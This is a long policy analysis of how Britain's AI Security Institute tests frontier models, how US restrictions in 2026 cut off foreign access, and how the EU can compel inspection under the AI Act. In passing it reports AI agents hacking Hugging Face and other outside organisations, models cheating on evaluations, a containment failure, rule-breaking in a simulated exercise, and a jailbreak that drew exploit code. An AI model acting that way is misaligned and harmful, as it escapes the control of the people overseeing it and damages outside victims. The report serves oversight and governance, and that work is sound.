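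These numbers went out of date quickly. In 2025 a model completed one of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks for the first time, and by 2026 GPT-5.5 was passing most of them.

The Trends Report also has the clearest measure of whether safeguards are improving. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but while one model's protections against biological misuse took them about ten minutes to defeat, those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Some of that improvement may be due to AISI's own attacks, but the developers were building stronger filters anyway, so it is impossible to say how much.

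For the 2026 models, there is more public evidence of AISI's access than of its results. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, and that it used the access to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This doesn't show whether Anthropic changed either model as a result. AISI's published scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 measure ability, which a developer may not intend to reduce. OpenAI included AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in the model's system card, so customers can at least read that it sometimes broke the rules of a simulated exercise.

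AISI was testing the latest generation of models by 12 October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Any findings came too late to affect the launch of the 22 September models, but they could still lead to better safeguards, because the developer of a closed model can change its filters at any time.

Some of AISI's most solid work needs no early access. Its study of political persuasion, published in *Science*, covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changes to the prompt made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The same methods also tended to make the models less accurate. The study did not test a forthcoming product, so developers had no release to change, but governments could check and use the evidence without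 any company's permission.

### Inspect

AISI released Inspect, its open-source testing software, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that controls how the model attempts them, and a scorer that checks whether each attempt succeeded. For a hacking test, the dataset might describe twenty vulnerable programs, the solver might let the model run commands on a sealed-off computer, and the scorer might check whether the model retrieved a hidden flag.

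Inspect's parts are separate, so a tester can swap in a new model without changing anything else. Inspect also keeps a full log of each attempt, which staff can check for cheating or a broken task. Without such a tool, every new institute would have to write this software itself, and two institutes might report different scores only because their code differed.

Besides other national institutes, independent evaluators use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. METR moved its testing to it. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point for AI evaluations, and that seems fair. Its spread gives the UK some influence over how others test models, but not over which models they can test. A developer can also use Inspect to run its own evaluations without showing AISI anything.

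### How much influence does AISI have?

AISI has helped developers find and fix flaws. The companies and the government say so, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described particular repairs. These fixes matter even if nothing else changed, because a safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat will stop people who would have got past one that takes ten minutes.

There is much less evidence that AISI can change decisions about release. When ministers defend its record, they point to vulnerabilities that developers fixed, but they have not named a launch that a company delayed or cancelled because of AISI's findings. Such cases could have gone unreported, since a company would have little wish to publicise one and AISI might have promised not to. But effects that outsiders cannot see are a weak basis for claiming that the voluntary system works in an emergency, when a fix might cost a developer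 weeks of sales.

AISI's part in strengthening commitments is also indirect. Governments negotiated the Seoul promises through a summit. AISI made those talks more credible by showing that a state could test models competently, and it has advised on how companies should design their safety frameworks. Still, developers have many other reasons to adopt stricter frameworks, including their own researchers' worries and new laws in California and the EU.

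AISI's influence is easiest to see inside the British government. On 29 November 2026, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this had brought AI closer to improving itself without human involvement. The next day, Burnham read passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for "a new conversation about AI" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

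The prime minister had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, before the letter, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter gave him a technical judgement from his own officials, so he did not have to rely on what the companies told him.

Critics of the voluntary approach can point to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models had not prevented Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The minister replied that a number of those instances were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. The exchange does not establish whether AISI had tested Grok's image generator, so the case may reflect the limits of AISI's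 remit more than the quality of its tests.

### Does goodwill soften the findings?

AISI needs developers' permission to test their models, which gives it a reason not to embarrass them. An embarrassed company could share its next model later, offer less access or find another tester. Without falsifying anything, AISI could leave out a company's name, describe a serious failure in mild language, or wait to publish until after the launch. AISI kept models anonymous in 2024 and combined results in its Trends Report. Both choices are consistent with this worry, although AISI may have had other reasons, such as keeping attackers from learning which model was easiest to break.

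The movement of staff adds to the concern, because people who used to work at frontier developers now help run the institute that tests them, and some may hope to go back. This would be hard to avoid, since very few people elsewhere know how frontier models work.

The argument for confidentiality is that a developer is more likely to hand over prototypes of its safeguards, and to admit that they fail, if it trusts the tester to keep the details private until the flaws are fixed. Security researchers follow a similar practice when they report flaws in ordinary software. AISI has also become more open. In 2026 it published named scores, reported cheating by all five frontier models it checked, and disclosed a containment failure of its own and named the two models that caused it. De Zoete and Burnikell told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and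 that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

That last warning was blunt, but it was about the whole industry, and no single company lost anything by it. A harder test would be a finding that named a developer and that the developer disputed shortly before a launch. AISI could reduce the doubt without helping attackers if it published, after a delay, how many serious flaws it reported to each company and how many the company fixed before release. Software security bodies already publish such records.

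Parliament could provide another check, but it has had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. The Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to the institute that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when members would be away.

### Should sharing models become a legal duty?

After the 2024 election, the British government told the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation and that it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to give AISI a statutory basis, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The bill was to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers, according to press reports cited in the Tony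 Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. No such bill has reached Parliament.

Pressure for legislation grew in 2026. In a Lords debate in June, a speaker called for the government's AI principles to be put into statute and for businesses to appoint AI responsible officers (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026), by then the minister for AI, told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

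*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the most developed case for a law. The committee praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It lists ten gaps in British law, including no power to require access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

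A legal power to access models would fill only the first of these gaps. AISI would see every model in time, but developers could still ignore its findings. To make them respond, the UK would also need agreed thresholds of acceptable risk and someone with the authority to stop a release. AISI is not a regulator, and if it became one, developers might stop telling it about weaknesses for fear of being punished. Parliament could avoid this by giving a separate body the power to stop releases and leaving AISI to supply the evidence.

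On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing. He told the BBC that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that a British law could restrict access to technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The interview followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (2026). Burnham had named independent verification as one of the principles he wants in a G20 agreement in 2027. The two positions are compatible if the government believes that only a group of countries can impose such a rule, but in the meantime AISI depends on developers' goodwill.

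Reynolds's worry is reasonable, because the UK is a smaller market than the EU and a company could launch there late or not at all. That risk would depend on how burdensome the rules were. A duty to give AISI a few weeks with a model, under strict security, would cost a developer little compared with its British revenue, and most frontier developers already say they accept the principle. A power to block a release would be much more likely to keep companies away.

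The cases of late sharing also suggest that an access law would help in some situations more than others. It would have given AISI a legal claim against Google in 2025, when the company seems to have acted on its own. It would have helped less in September 2026, because a developer facing both a British duty and a White House request could have kept its model out of the UK. A badly written law could make access worse. Companies now give AISI prototypes and models that do not refuse requests because they find the collaboration useful, and a company compelled to share might provide only what the statute requires. The law would need to specify the type and length of access and let developers offer more.

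For now the government is taking a narrower route by considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025 to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services. The Cabinet Office says the changes could cover how organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where an AI system evades human oversight. Such reports would give AISI information it now lacks, but only after something had gone wrong. The government has not proposed using the bill to require testing before release.

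### A different job for AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should rely less on early access, since it can no longer take that access for granted. One of their proposals is to build a British AI assurance industry around AISI, with firms that check AI systems for customers and regulators. AISI would maintain Inspect as a common standard, which would lower costs for new firms. It would also help define what an evaluator must be able to do before the government trusts it with critical infrastructure such as power or water. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing bodies in other fields, could then approve the firms that qualify, and government contracts would provide early demand.

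According to a government report, the industry now provides 12,500 jobs and contributes more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) gives a projection of $276 billion for the world market by 2030, which covers alignment, security, authentication and risk management as well as auditing. The foundation says most of these technologies still need investment in research before they can operate at scale.

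Audits of frontier developers would make up a tiny part of such a market. Even at several million dollars a year each, auditing five developers would bring in tens of millions at most. British assurance firms would therefore earn most of their money from banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI. This could make AI safer to use in Britain and give the government a larger pool of testers to hire from. But it would not make OpenAI or Anthropic more likely to delay a model unless large customers began to insist on a certificate before buying.

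They also propose that AISI research verification, which concerns developers more directly. Verification means checking a company's claims about how it built, trained or tested an AI system. For example, an inspector might want to confirm that a data centre is not being used for a forbidden training run, while the company wants to keep its model weights and customer data secret. If verification worked, a government could rely on a developer's promises even without an early copy of the model, and rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it has the technical staff and belongs to neither AI superpower. The government said in October 2026 that it would set out support for British verification work in the coming months.

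They would have AISI do this with ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research. That partnership would need its own safeguards. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to stay on while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. The committee's chair called this "a clear conflict of interest". It would be hard to persuade other countries to trust a verification method if a developer's lobbyist led the body that paid for it.

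Work on assurance and verification would also take time from the hundred or so technical staff who run AISI's evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept this and warn against overloading them, for instance by having AISI become a research funder. AISI already does some of this by supporting the Alignment Project, a consortium that distributes up to £27 million for research. A wider remit without more money would probably mean fewer or shallower tests of new models. Developers and other governments listen to AISI because of those tests, and its staff would find it harder to judge a developer's claims without regular contact with the most capable systems.

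## What happens when the US government restricts foreign access to models?

The US government showed in 2026 that it could stop American companies from sharing unreleased models with AISI. In June it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. It reversed both decisions within weeks.

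### The June ban

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not yet release it to the public. Members of the programme, called Project Glasswing, use it to search their own software for weaknesses before attackers find them. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list that includes Australia, Japan, South Korea and seven EU members.

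A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong filters against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to Glasswing partners. AISI and the US government had both tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

On Friday 12 June, the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive. Until then, American export controls had focused on AI chips and the tools for making them. The law firm Greenberg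 Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had applied them to a specific frontier model.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* explains that cloud providers know their users' locations but not their citizenship.

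The government gave no details of its security concern in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

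Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt nearly every launch in the industry. It did not object to the power itself, and two days earlier had called for the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks through a fair process based on technical facts. Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The timing doesn't prove that this dispute influenced the order.

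Access returned in stages, starting with American users. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give more than 100 American companies and federal agencies access to Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

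The reasons for the reversal are fairly well documented. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. The Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised US agencies expanded early access to its most capable models, and staff and computing power to help test them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

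Middle powers hope their own testing will get them a stronger safeguard and a promise of early access. The US government got both in 18 days because it could switch the product off. But a government can also use that power over a flaw that doesn't warrant it. If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, and the fix made the model refuse more harmless coding requests.

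The ban revived an argument in Australia about dependence. Richard Marles, the defence minister, told a conference that the country should "build some agency" in AI, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, had negotiated access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in computer systems. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* urged the government to protect that access, arguing that American policy was heading towards restriction even if this order was a clumsy attempt to rein in one company.

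### GPT-5.6 and the American testing framework

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request. The government had individually approved each of the roughly 20 partners, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to the process, warning that it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including "global partners who need them". OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

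Accounts differ on how voluntary this was. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, write at one point that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" OpenAI and at another that it barred the public release. OpenAI could in principle have refused a request, but the government had just taken a competitor's best product off the market, so refusing would have been an obvious risk.

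The government had already begun building a more regular system on 2 June, ten days before the ban, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly creates no licensing or permit system, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

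CAISI also tests models under its own agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026.

The White House finished the new framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner. Allies therefore could not tell which models the framework covered or whether their testers would qualify.

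In practice, the government may already have gone beyond the order. In July, CNBC reported that officials were deciding who could join Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

### The September request

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" but not to AISI. On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from AISI until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The reports mention no legal order behind the request.

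A senior US official told *Politico* that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with partners. The official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". If so, the policy still left AISI time to work on Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

The security argument is reasonable for a model like Mythos 5.1. If it can find unknown flaws in government computers, officials will want time to fix them, and the model could leak from each new organisation given access. The argument is much weaker for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies were about to sell to the public. Letting a close ally's testers see those models a few weeks early would have added little risk.

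Britain responded mainly through private diplomacy. On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI. The newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

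British lobbying may have worked partly because it came at a good time. Two days before the report, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models, which suggests the administration was becoming more interested in safety anyway.

It is also unclear whether the restored access has lasted. The Cabinet Office said on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, so access had resumed by then. But that was only a day after the reported reversal, and the reports of the reversal mention no written guarantee of access to later models.

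### Using a model and testing it

The American restrictions affected two kinds of access differently. Access for use lets a bank, hospital or intelligence agency run a model for its own work. Access for testing lets evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, preferably before release and with the filters off. A Japanese utility in Project Glasswing could use Mythos to repair its own software, but its government would learn little about how the model might fail or whom it might help.

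| US action | Form | Effect on foreign customers | Effect on AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June: ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding export-control directive | Lost both models; Fable 5 returned on 1 July | Covered by the ban's wording, with no exemption mentioned |
| 26 June: limited release of GPT-5.6 | Request to OpenAI | Most waited until July, as did most Americans | No separate restriction reported |
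| September: hold on new models | Request to Anthropic and OpenAI | Could buy Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at launch, but could not get Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly received none of these models before launch |

The June order was a response to a jailbreak, and nothing in the public account suggests that US officials wanted to stop British safety testing. The order covered AISI's staff because most of them are presumably not American. A tester can therefore lose access through a decision aimed at something else, even if it has good relations with the developer. Anthropic had worked with AISI on Fable's safeguards only weeks before the order. In September, Anthropic said it wanted to expand access to Mythos 5.1 to international partners "as quickly as possible", but it was coordinating the timing with the US government.

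A more optimistic reading of these events is that 2026 was a messy period in which officials were working out how to handle models with new cyber abilities, and that the process should become more predictable. The government lifted each restriction within weeks, after a developer had fixed a flaw or an ally had complained. American companies also want foreign customers, which gives Washington a commercial reason to keep access open.

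That may be right for customers, who can usually use an older model for three weeks. It is less reassuring for testers, who often have a week or less with a model before release. Even a brief hold can take up that whole period, and lifting the hold later does not restore the lost testing time.

The restrictions could also tighten. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy think this depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best models stay ahead of cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, they expect national security agencies to push for much stricter limits and allied governments to lobby for special access. If the gap is small, the United States gains less by withholding a model, because foreigners can get something nearly as good elsewhere.

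### Could an agreement guarantee access?

Several proposals would replace ad hoc access with a formal agreement. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, wants middle powers to negotiate national framework agreements with the major developers. Under each agreement, the developer would provide AI services directly to the government, and the agreement would set guarantees for the contracts that local companies sign. Leicht thinks ordinary subscriptions are too unreliable for something an economy depends on, because young companies often change their prices and products, and customers have little power to enforce the terms.

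Leicht distinguishes three risks. A supplier might raise prices or offer a worse service, and a country can protect itself by making it easy to switch between models. A supplier might also run short of computing power and serve its home market first. Countries can't stockpile AI services as they can oil, so Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries and building some at home. Finally, a government might cut off access. Leicht suggests preparing for this with secure domestic systems for national security work and, as a fallback, a somewhat weaker model from a friendly country, such as one from Mistral.

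Leicht made these proposals before the June ban, which tested several of them. Diversification would have helped, because the ban covered only two models and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Leicht also described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time, but the US government cut off the entire world over one disputed jailbreak and restored access within three weeks. Officials may be more willing to impose a ban than Leicht assumed, although the quick reversal could also mean they decided it was doing too much harm.

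A framework agreement of this kind would bind the developer and the importing government. If the developer broke it because another use of its chips was more profitable, the importer could seek compensation. But the US government could also stop the developer from honouring the agreement, even though it is not a party, because a contract with a foreign government does not exempt an American company from export-control orders. Leicht's framework covers the use of models, but a buyer could add a clause on testing that specified which models the developer must share and for how long. The fallbacks would not help a tester, who cannot learn about an unreleased Anthropic model by studying one from Mistral. Having several suppliers would not have helped in September either, when the White House made the same request of both companies.

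The United States Studies Centre makes a related case for Australia in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*. It accepts that Australia will rely on American models and wants the country to bargain over the terms. It recommends a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States, memoranda of understanding with American labs, and a condition that data centres built in Australia come with access to AI services.

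Britain's experience with the first two is discouraging. The UK already had a Technology Prosperity Deal, but Leicht, who admired much of it, noted that it had stalled. AISI's voluntary arrangements with developers did not protect its access in September either. Such documents state both sides' intentions, but either side can usually withdraw with few consequences.

The data-centre condition is stronger because Australia could withhold, for example, permission to build or a connection to the power grid. A company that had spent billions of dollars on a site would also have a reason to argue Australia's case in Washington. But the June directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so Australians would have lost access to Fable 5 even if it had been running on servers in Sydney. The condition would work only if the US government agreed in advance to exempt models hosted in Australia.

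In Australia, The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* calls reliance on negotiated access "a risk, not a strategy" for the most critical systems, because another country can switch them off. That is a good argument for keeping a domestic fallback in defence or the power grid, but it doesn't apply to testing. Whatever Australia builds for itself, it can examine a foreign company's unreleased model only if someone grants it access or a law compels the company to.

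The US government caused both interruptions, so an agreement on testing should be between governments. Such cooperation has precedents, including the two institutes' joint tests in 2024. When the American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year, it planned to work closely with AISI on its feedback to the companies, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

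The agreement could name AISI as a trusted partner under the American framework and exempt its vetted staff from export controls on models under test. It would also have to settle which country tests first. If American testers used their full 30 days and AISI then took the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as appropriate, the developer would wait about 58 days to launch. Few companies would accept that when competitors are close behind. Testing in parallel would take about a month, but Washington would have to give up the head start it asked for in September. A compromise might give American officials a week or two alone with the most dangerous models and let both countries start testing the rest at the same time.

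Developers could still undermine such a deal by declining to take part, because testing is voluntary in both countries. A president could also withdraw from the deal, or make an exception for a model that seemed especially dangerous. By withdrawing, the United States would lose AISI's free testing, which finds flaws in products that American agencies and companies use every day. But the White House was willing to go without that help in September, so an ally that wants a dependable agreement will probably have to offer more than good testing.

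## Can the EU compel foreign developers to open their models to inspection?

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a company that sells a frontier model in the EU to open it for testing, and can fine the company if it refuses. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent formal questions to developers but had not announced a test of any model.

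### How a foreign model comes under EU law

The AI Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider is usually the model's developer. A company that sells programmers in Warsaw access to a model on an American server is therefore covered. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, whom the Commission can deal with under European law.

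All these providers must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission should therefore hear about a frontier model while it is still in training.

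The provider can argue that its model is not dangerous enough to count. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and its guidance lists the model's autonomy and use of tools as possible grounds.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

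An AI developer can still launch a model without approval from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, whereas a drug company must wait for a regulator to clear a new medicine. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, an exclusion that became important after the hacking incidents of July 2026.

### From a letter to a fine

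The European Commission says its "first tool of choice" remains what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss safety practices with a provider. It held these for a year before its powers began. If they fail, it can demand documents and information. Refusing such a demand is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

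Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can then evaluate the model to check whether the provider is obeying the law, if documents have not settled the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a formal alert from its Scientific Panel. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts.

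The Act mentions access through an interface or to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, goes much further. The Commission can issue a decision requiring access to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's own employees can see. Testers may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the service, since a slow interface could make a test with thousands of runs impractical.

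The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would record what its testers do, which protects the tests from the developer. On paper, the regulation gives the Commission deeper access than developers have voluntarily given outside evaluators, and would let its testers study a closed model's internal activity.

The Commission may struggle to find independent experts, because few organisations can test frontier models well and several of the best get their experience by working with developers. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It only has to consider these ties, so the rule may not exclude such testers, but a company could use the ties to challenge an unwelcome result. The Commission can appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly.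 They include Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI.

If an evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. This comes closest to a power to stop a launch, but the Commission would have to know enough about the model in time to use it.

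Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A contested fine could take much longer to resolve than the few months that often separate one frontier model from the next.

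A foreign developer might be unable to comply even if it wanted to. If the Commission had demanded Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for testing during the American ban of June 2026, Anthropic could not have satisfied both the Commission and the US government. It could have withdrawn the models from the EU market, but the Commission would still have been unable to test them.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

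The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, took effect in July 2026. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It did not change the duties of providers whose models carry systemic risk or the Commission's powers over those providers, so the powers began on schedule.

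The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, when the same company makes the product and the underlying model. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. They can impose daily penalties on companies that resist. Officials could use these powers at OpenAI's office in Dublin but not at its data centres in Texas. The powers are also for enforcing the rules on systems, many of which do not yet apply, so for now they do little to help officials inspect a frontier model.

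### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act states its duties in a few lines. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet them. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the chapter writes a framework setting out its risk thresholds and safeguards. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must not release the model. The company gives the AI Office a report on the model by launch, or a preliminary one if the full report needs up to 15 more business days. After a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model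 copying itself out of the company's control.

The Code also requires the company to have independent outside evaluators test the model, in addition to its own staff. The company can skip outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

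After launch, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. METR and AISI have received similar access under voluntary agreements. But the company chooses the evaluators before launch and judges whether they are qualified, and a reluctant company could use the exceptions to avoid the tests. The AI Office would have to investigate a claim that no suitable evaluator was available.

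Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it does in some other way. Signing doesn't protect a company from investigation. Under the Omnibus, the Code does not create a legal presumption that its signatories comply. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve such a code through a legal act.

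### The first four months of enforcement

OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face before the powers took effect, and on 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Officials said the same day that the Commission was in talks with both companies, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters).

By early September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, to companies it did not name. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

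In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily sent documents about the hacks, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. This differs modestly from the British system, where AISI could only have asked again.

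On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced any compulsory access to a model, order to change or withdraw one, or fine under these rules.

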